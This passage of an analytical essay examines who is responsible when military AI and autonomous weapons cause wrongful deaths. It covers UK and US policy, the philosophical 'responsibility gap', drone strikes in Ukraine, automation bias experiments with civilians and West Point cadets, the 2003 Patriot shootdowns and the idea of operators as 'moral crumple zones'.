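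In Britain, the Responsible AI Senior Officer works at a higher level. Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence must submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check, but a statement covering a whole service will not reveal an individual bad order. When a system moves between organisations, the outgoing officer must ensure that the recipient has proper arrangements for accountability, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk.

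Another British rule is more useful to a commander. For every agreed use of a system, somebody must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. Staff must re-examine this if the use changes, for example if a commander wants to turn a reconnaissance drone into a strike drone.

### Human judgment and senior review in the United States

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

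Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. The second group verifies, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that somebody will monitor changes in its use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that training and doctrine must also enable commanders to understand the system's capabilities and limitations. Commanders therefore have a good reason to refuse a weapon that arrives without this training.

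One of several exemptions from senior review covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles aimed at a ship therefore needs no senior review, but a commander who wants to let the same gun select people as targets must first get approval. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last category includes much of the software that recommends targets.

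The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement implying that no weapon had yet gone through the review, either because none had met the criteria or because each had received a waiver. More recent Pentagon statements were ambiguous. The public record does not show that the review has stopped any proposals, though it may have discouraged some.

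The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the latest public one, although the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, required an update by early September. President Trump also told the department to review the directive every year after that, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is its first fixed revision cycle. Commanders therefore have to work with the 2023 version while knowing that their leaders intend to replace it.

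The order also makes commanders at every level "responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Elsewhere it requires AI to operate lawfully, but it does not specify what a commander owes to civilians in a war zone.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would protect people if the revision compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate defence bill would put the human judgment rule into law and, according to Arms Control Today, require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. A legislative provision in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the secretary to notify Congress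 of any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was issued.

There is less agreement about what the directive should cover. CSIS would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. CSIS's proposal fits how commanders now work, since software recommendations can shape an attack long before anybody activates a weapon. But it could also send three senior officials so many systems that they would have little time to examine any of them.

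### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that no policy can always find someone who deserves blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so its makers and users cannot always predict what it will do.
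3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
4. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow considered who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, because its users accepted that risk. He thought it would also be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine the machine's actions. He argued that the machine itself cannot be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Since he held that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

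Critics usually dispute Matthias's first premise. A man who fires a rifle into the air above a crowded city cannot predict where the bullet will land, but he is responsible for firing it. Similarly, a commander who fields an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, even without controlling everything the weapon does. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt made a similar legal argument in 2013, that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for that decision.

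Sparrow anticipated part of this. He accepted that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that may miss, but thought the comparison fails once a machine chooses its own targets. His objection has some merit, because gunners have tables that show how widely their shells scatter, while nobody may know how a learning system's errors are distributed. But this uncertainty is a reason not to launch, and we can fairly hold a commander who launches anyway responsible for acting in ignorance.

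The reply does not remove the gap completely. If the commander studied good tests, set tight limits and took a reasonable risk, and the drone still killed a family, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same can happen with an ordinary shell, so Sparrow's moral premise looks too strong unless he also wants to rule out artillery. If superiors order a commander to use a weapon whose faults they have concealed, most of the responsibility moves to them.

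People are blamed less for taking a risk than for murder, so they can escape serious punishment for a terrible mistake even when no AI is involved. After the American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015, which killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the errors were unintentional.

The state that fielded the weapon has obligations even when no individual is to blame. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where the case demands it, liable to pay compensation for violations. A victim's family may care more about an explanation and a payment than about which officer was negligent. Accountable Officers can help because they have to explain a decision even if they were not at fault.

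### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone responsible had chosen its final target without an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation.

The drones carried cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. The experts believe an operator sets a destination, such as a petrol station, and the drone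 then picks something there to hit, such as a propane tank.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody steered the drone in its last moments. The claim that software selected the target depends mainly on the code, because a drone without an antenna could also follow stored images to a fixed point. All the investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed their computers, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

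The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific target. If the account is right, people decided to attack a petrol station in a large city and to use an experimental drone that nobody could call back.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But he also reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. They may therefore have been killed by a flying error rather than a targeting error, and a conventional drone could have made the same error. Even a perfect hit on a propane tank could have killed people nearby.

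The commander's responsibility depends first on whether the petrol station was a military objective. If it was not, attacking it was unlawful with any weapon, and the drone's autonomy creates no gap in responsibility. If the station supplied the Russian army's enemies with fuel, it might have been a lawful target, but the commander still had to judge whether the likely civilian deaths would be excessive. Giving up the ability to cancel the attack should have made the commander more careful before launch. So someone can still be responsible even if Matthias is right that nobody could predict exactly what this drone would do.

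Proving a crime would be much harder, because investigators would need to identify the commander and show what he or she knew. Ukraine joined the Rome Statute in 2025, and the ICC can prosecute war crimes on Ukrainian territory even though Russia is not a member. But Russia is unlikely to hand over its officers or their test results, and that is a bigger obstacle to a trial than the drone's autonomy.

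Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with binding duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Company liability might help when a weapons maker has hidden a fault. It would be poorly suited to the maker of the computer in this drone. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the model is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

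Sparrow's worry better fits a case from Bakhmut, also in Ukraine, where ten autonomous drones attacked a field about two years ago and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". "Everything" would include a soldier trying to surrender. Before launching such a weapon, a commander has to be confident that nobody in the area is entitled to protection, and expect this to stay true until the last drone has exploded.

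### The school in Iran

Cole and Wilkinson, who criticise Britain's AI safeguards, state as fact that the United States struck a school in Iran in 2026, but say only that AI reportedly had a role in choosing the target.

Although AI's involvement matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep using a system, the commander's legal duty to take all feasible steps to verify a target is the same whether the information comes from software, paper files or a spy. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners who were not using AI got the location of a Yugoslav military office wrong and their databases failed to show that the embassy had moved. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

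Commanders can anticipate that data will go out of date. Suppose a target list contains 1,000 buildings, 2% of buildings change their use each year, and analysts last checked the list five years ago. About 96 entries will now be wrong. If analysts had rechecked every building within the last three months, the figure would be about five. At 20 minutes a building, 40 analysts could recheck the whole list in a little over eight hours. That may be impossible during a battle, but it seems feasible before a planned campaign.

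A commander could therefore forbid attacks on any building whose file is older than a set limit. Recent images might show children, a playground or a new wall between a school and a neighbouring base. The commander could also require a search for evidence that the target is civilian, since a check that only confirms the coordinates will miss a change in the building's use. A second person who consults the same old database does not provide an independent check. If doubt remained, the commander could postpone the strike, or at least attack when a school would be empty.

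If the reports are accurate, the human checks in Iran were too weak, too hurried or aimed at the wrong thing. One commander would not be responsible for every failure, because intelligence staff maintain target files, and senior commanders set the pace and decide how many analysts to assign. Investigators should ask who knew how old the data was, and who could have required a fresh check but did not. They should also ask whether anyone reviewed the software before it was used in targeting, because a tool that only recommends targets can fall outside Directive 3000.09.

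The ICC has no ordinary jurisdiction over the strike because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute. However, dereliction of duty is an offence under American military law even when it results from neglect, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

### Letting subordinates question the machine

A commander who approves dozens of recommendations a day relies on subordinates to notice the bad ones. Those subordinates may hesitate to speak up, partly because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and partly because it is embarrassing to delay an attack and be wrong. But nobody has a duty to obey a machine's recommendation, because it is not an order.

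The UK Ministry of Defence requires its organisations to have an open culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss an AI system's problems and help assess its ethical risks. This rule works well in project meetings but is harder to follow during a night operation, when a junior analyst may have only 90 seconds to contradict both the software and a colonel.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. They later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly. Officers who heard about that might have concluded that questioning a computer would harm their careers.

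Commanders have to accept that many challenges will be mistaken. If software makes 200 recommendations and 12 are wrong, subordinates might challenge 30, including nine of the 12. Those nine challenges would stop wrongful attacks, but the other 21, at ten minutes each, would delay sound attacks by a total of three and a half hours. Some of the delayed targets will escape, and occasionally one will go on to kill somebody. But if a commander punishes people for mistaken challenges, subordinates will soon stop raising correct ones too.

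Commanders can make it easier for people to speak up by asking the most junior person for an opinion first, before giving their own. In training, they can plant false recommendations and praise the people who stop them. They can also record every challenge and its outcome, and send the record to the developers. These habits will fail under time pressure if the commander measures the unit by how many targets it approves. Hegseth's plan to tie funding to the use of AI puts a related pressure on American units.

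The Cove's article proposes that a legal officer run through five questions before a strike, the last being what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The legal officer has only 30 seconds, or six seconds a question. That is enough time to learn that nobody knows where the data came from, but too little to trace its source. The unit should therefore decide beforehand which answers will automatically stop the strike, so that a nervous captain does not have to win an argument. It should also make someone other than the commander responsible for raising objections. The article tells its readers, "You can say no", and this applies to commanders too. Subordinates who have seen their commander refuse a recommendation will find it easier to question the next one.

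## What operators are responsible for

Operators are often the last people who could prevent a mistaken attack and the easiest to blame if one happens. Being allowed to question a machine is little use to them if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

### Four conditions

Suppose a drone's software marks a farmer's pickup as a rocket launcher, an analyst confirms the mark and a crew attacks. It is fair to hold the analyst responsible if they had time to look properly, could check the mark against another source, such as the video, and could have refused to confirm it or stopped the attack. The analyst must also have known what the software does and where it fails, including that it confuses irrigation pipes with rocket tubes.

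If any of these is missing, the analyst has an excuse. An analyst who had never heard about the pipes had no special reason to zoom in, and one with five seconds had no time to. An analyst who saw only a red square on a map had nothing to compare it with. If the attack would have gone ahead whatever the analyst said, the confirmation was a formality.

Operators can meet these conditions to different degrees, and they are sometimes to blame for falling short. An operator who skipped the training on pipes cannot plead ignorance. But operators must rely on other people for most of what they need to meet the conditions.

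| Condition | Operator's duty | What others must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Learn its weaknesses and keep it within its limits | Error rates for different conditions, and training that covers failures |
| Time | Check the output instead of just confirming it | A workload that leaves time for checking |
| Another source | Compare the two and question any disagreement | A source that does not rely on the same data or software |
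| Power to refuse or stop | Refuse when the doubt is serious | A stop control that works, and commanders who do not punish honest refusals |

Operators also have a duty to report errors, even when nobody got hurt, because developers can only correct the errors they hear about.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where they can trust a system and when it is most likely to fail. Operators need the same information in a form they can use at night with a queue of targets. According to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), people under pressure drift from assessing evidence to confirming a recommendation.

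A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If the software and a human observer each misidentify one vehicle in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one vehicle in 100. If the observer sees the software's answer first and always agrees with it, both will be wrong about one in ten.

People can mislead one another in this way without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If the snipers and gunners already expected the enemy because of the intercepts, Ramos had less confirmation than it seemed.

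An operator's power to refuse matters legally as well as morally. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a subordinate for a war crime only if the subordinate was legally obliged to obey it, the subordinate did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An operator who merely followed a machine's recommendation has an even weaker defence.

### How automation bias defeats a check

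Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as reportedly happened before the American strike on a school in Iran. It can also lead an operator to overlook something because the software gave no alert (an error of omission), as when a surrender aid gives no alert and the crew treats that as permission to attack.

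Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the 50 errors leaves 25, or 2.5% of all recommendations. A reviewer who catches a tenth leaves 45, or 4.5%, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. The unit's records would look much the same in both cases, with every target marked as checked by a person.

Reviewers can become worse at catching errors when the software improves. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the software's error rate from 5% to 3%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only a tenth of them instead of half. Uncaught errors would then rise from 2.5% to 2.7% of all recommendations.

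Operators can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who disregarded their computers' correct data. An operator who rejected every recommendation would avoid automation bias but would also lose the benefit of the good advice.

### Experiments on civilians and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively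 tested and others as still in testing, and whether the advice was right was determined at random.

The chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more willing to follow AI as they gain a little familiarity with it, then less willing once they know it well. Participants who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often, over 25% of the time if they got no practice rounds right, compared with 18% if they got every one right. However, these figures include people who sensibly corrected a mistake, so they measure reliance on AI, which is only sometimes a bias.

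In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for bias only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

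| Result with AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimated chances are about double the raw shares because the AI was wrong in only about half the trials. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

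Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This is probably a mistake. The experiment's design implies about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. In many of those trials, the cadet must have been right from the start and the AI agreed. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so people with no reason to switch may account for most of the 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

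The result on wrong advice is more convincing, as is the finding that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Operators should respond to evidence of testing as the cadets did.

It is less clear that West Point's training caused the difference. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and they got only 52% of the practice rounds right. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the effect of training, and one of them works at West Point. The cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from a night shift in a war. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias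 in a military population, so little is known about this bias in serving operators.

Explanations from the software do not reliably prevent operators from over-relying on it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of industrial work, cites research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. For example, an analyst who would have doubted the bare label "rocket launcher" on a vehicle may accept it when the software adds a fluent paragraph of reasons.

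A test of operators should measure whether they catch the machine's errors and whether they accept its correct output. If a unit plants false recommendations in training, it should also count the correct recommendations its operators reject.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

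The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at it. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide. It fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

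The battery's crew could not have known that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The cause was probably a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded those codes into this battery. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

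Other people had chosen the settings that shaped what the crew saw. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

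The crew had the power to hold fire but met little else in the four conditions. It did not know how easily the software could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile, it had a minute to decide, and its main independent check was a signal that the Tornado could not answer. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

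After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of the previous 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before any shot.

On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. A second battery and a command centre made the same error, and each one's report made the others more confident, according to the official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were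 in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile homed in on the F/A-18 instead of its intended target and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of who was at fault differ. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch, and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. He thinks this was unfair and wise only in hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. If Hawley is right about the order, the director had the power to stop the attack but did not realise it had begun.

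The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's mostly automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq, where batteries engaged nine enemy missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so the two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of engagements, though only about one in 20,000 flights. The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles but still wanted operators to have more control.

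The Army Research Laboratory concluded that the crews in these shootdowns did what they had been trained to do, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. People often cite the shootdowns as examples of automation bias, but that explanation puts too much of the blame on the operators' own thinking. Kahn and colleagues attribute the error to senior decisions, not an individual's bias, when an organisation tells people through its procedures to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

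After the war, an American general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and shows them how to query its classifications, but Hawley thinks their training is still too short. Hawley believes a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. Hawley also doubts that any training can make people reliable supervisors of such a system, because they are so bad at staying vigilant.

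### One operator and 17 vehicles

A Patriot crew watches one system, but in a 2018 trial in Australia a single operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. The operator used Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, estimate that this work would normally take about 68 people, or four for each vehicle. The developers never meant to deploy Allied IMPACT itself. Gaetjens and colleagues applied the five questions of the Australian ethics method to an imagined future version that forces might use in operations.

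The operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software suggests a vehicle and a route. Another module checks the plan against policies, such as those on airspace. Before the operator can release a weapon, a module called Authority Pathway leads them through nine steps based on the law of armed conflict.

An operator who divided an hour equally among 17 vehicles would have about three and a half minutes for each. If each of the nine steps took 20 seconds, releasing one weapon would take three minutes, during which nobody would be watching the other 16 vehicles. If the software has misidentified the target and the operator relies on its label throughout, the operator can confirm the same mistake at all nine steps.

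Gaetjens and colleagues wrote seven hypothetical scenarios to explore such problems. In one, a drone detects suspicious activity in a building. A ground robot goes in and finds no people, only toys and children's books, and the system classifies the occupants as probably children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters but aren't sure, because they have seen adult-sized figures and there were earlier reports of gunfire, but the car outside has child seats, which might be a trick. The system gives no confidence rating for its classification. The commander assumes it is reliable, and the operator uses Authority Pathway to release tear gas. The occupants turn out to be fighters, who attack the soldiers as they flee.

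The operator could have helped most by telling the commander that the robot had seen toys, not children. That would have required the system to show its evidence as well as its conclusion. The building was quiet, so there was time to ask, and the soldiers were an independent source. But the bad outcome does not show that restraint was wrong, since the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt.

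The choice of tear gas is a separate problem, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. The attack would therefore probably have been unlawful whoever was inside, but the scenario's list of key issues does not mention this. An operator who relied on the nine steps to settle every legal question could have completed them all and still broken the law.

In another scenario, software assigns a drone from the invented country of Dragonia to an operator from Aldova, its invented ally. The drone must still follow Dragonia's rules of engagement. During a pursuit, the mission crosses into a third country, where those rules do not allow the drone to fly. Troops on the ground are relying on it for protection, and it is too late to send another. The operator must either break the rules or leave the troops without cover.

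The people who designed the transfer bear most of the responsibility, because they let a drone change hands without checking whether its rules fitted the mission. The operator has a duty to report the conflict between the rules and the mission at once to a commander who can change the mission or seek permission from Dragonia. To do that before the drone reaches the border, the operator needs a screen that shows which country's rules apply and where they stop. It would be unfair to blame operators for breaking rules they never saw.

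Responsibility is even harder to assign when software monitors the operator. In a third scenario, the software detects that a tired operator is overloaded, shortens its notifications and takes over assigning vehicles. Its choices get worse as the available vehicles run out, and several missions fail. The operator could have asked for more detail but was busy with a difficult task. Gaetjens and colleagues doubt that it is fair to penalise someone for being tired. They also ask how much an operator must know about a recommendation before it is reasonable to hold that person accountable for approving it.

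They recommended a departmental framework to answer such questions, along with training for operators, commanders and developers. The proposals are sensible, but the study used invented scenarios, which cannot show how often the problems would occur. It was also small, with one full-time post for three months, and Devitt had helped to write the method it applied. The department later required training to be in proportion to risk, but this rule leaves open how much an operator has to understand.

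### The moral crumple zone

All this suggests a more cynical view of the operator's role. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary of Elish's idea by EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The operator takes the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent.

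On this view, a list of operators' duties could do harm. A ministry could buy a poor system, add a button marked "approve" and hold whoever presses it responsible. Investigators could then say the operator failed in the duty to check, even if nobody could have checked properly in the time available.

The Patriot cases fit this only partly. The recommended reprimand for the tactical director looks like a moral crumple zone, but Central Command took no disciplinary action, and the RAF's inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them outside the crew's control. Sparing the operator does not by itself make anyone else accountable, and the inquiry's published summary names no one who answered for the software's criteria or the missing equipment.

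Elish wants designers and regulators to address mismatches between control and responsibility, according to the University of Miami's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. Patriot had such a mismatch because its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A better design might warn operators that making a launcher ready will fire it, and ask them to confirm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

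Governments find training the easiest remedy to endorse. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had backed a political declaration that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are some evidence that this can work. But training can also make it easier to blame operators unfairly, because a ministry can produce the training certificate and say that the operator knew better. Training also can't give an operator more than a minute to decide or supply missing identification codes.

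The case for shared accountability is stronger. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) studied the Patriot shootdowns, the *Vincennes*, a 2017 collision involving the USS *McCain* and software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. In each case, software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk of an accident. Ding does not deny that operators also made mistakes.

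To avoid the problem of many hands, investigators should divide accountability according to what each person controlled. In the Tornado case, the crew could explain why they fired, the people who chose the classification criteria could explain why they were so broad, and the officers who deployed the battery could explain why they sent it without its communications equipment. Some of them may have had good reasons. Investigators should not stop at the crew's explanation just because the crew fired the missile.

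The idea of a moral crumple zone also should not excuse every operator. An analyst who knew about the pipes, had five minutes and a clear video, and confirmed the mark without looking has done something seriously wrong. Ramos immediately told a commander that the mistaken order in Afghanistan was "my decision and my responsibility". That was honourable, but an army that stopped its investigation there would not learn why three sources had agreed on the wrong location.

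Sometimes a ministry cannot give operators the time or information they need, perhaps because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. Automatic fire may still be justified, but the ministry should then stop presenting the operator's approval as human control and hold the officials who chose automatic fire responsible for it. In the United States, a weapon is also generally exempt from senior review if an operator selects its targets. If the operator approves whatever the software suggests, the weapon can therefore go without a review it needs, and the operator can be blamed when it fails.
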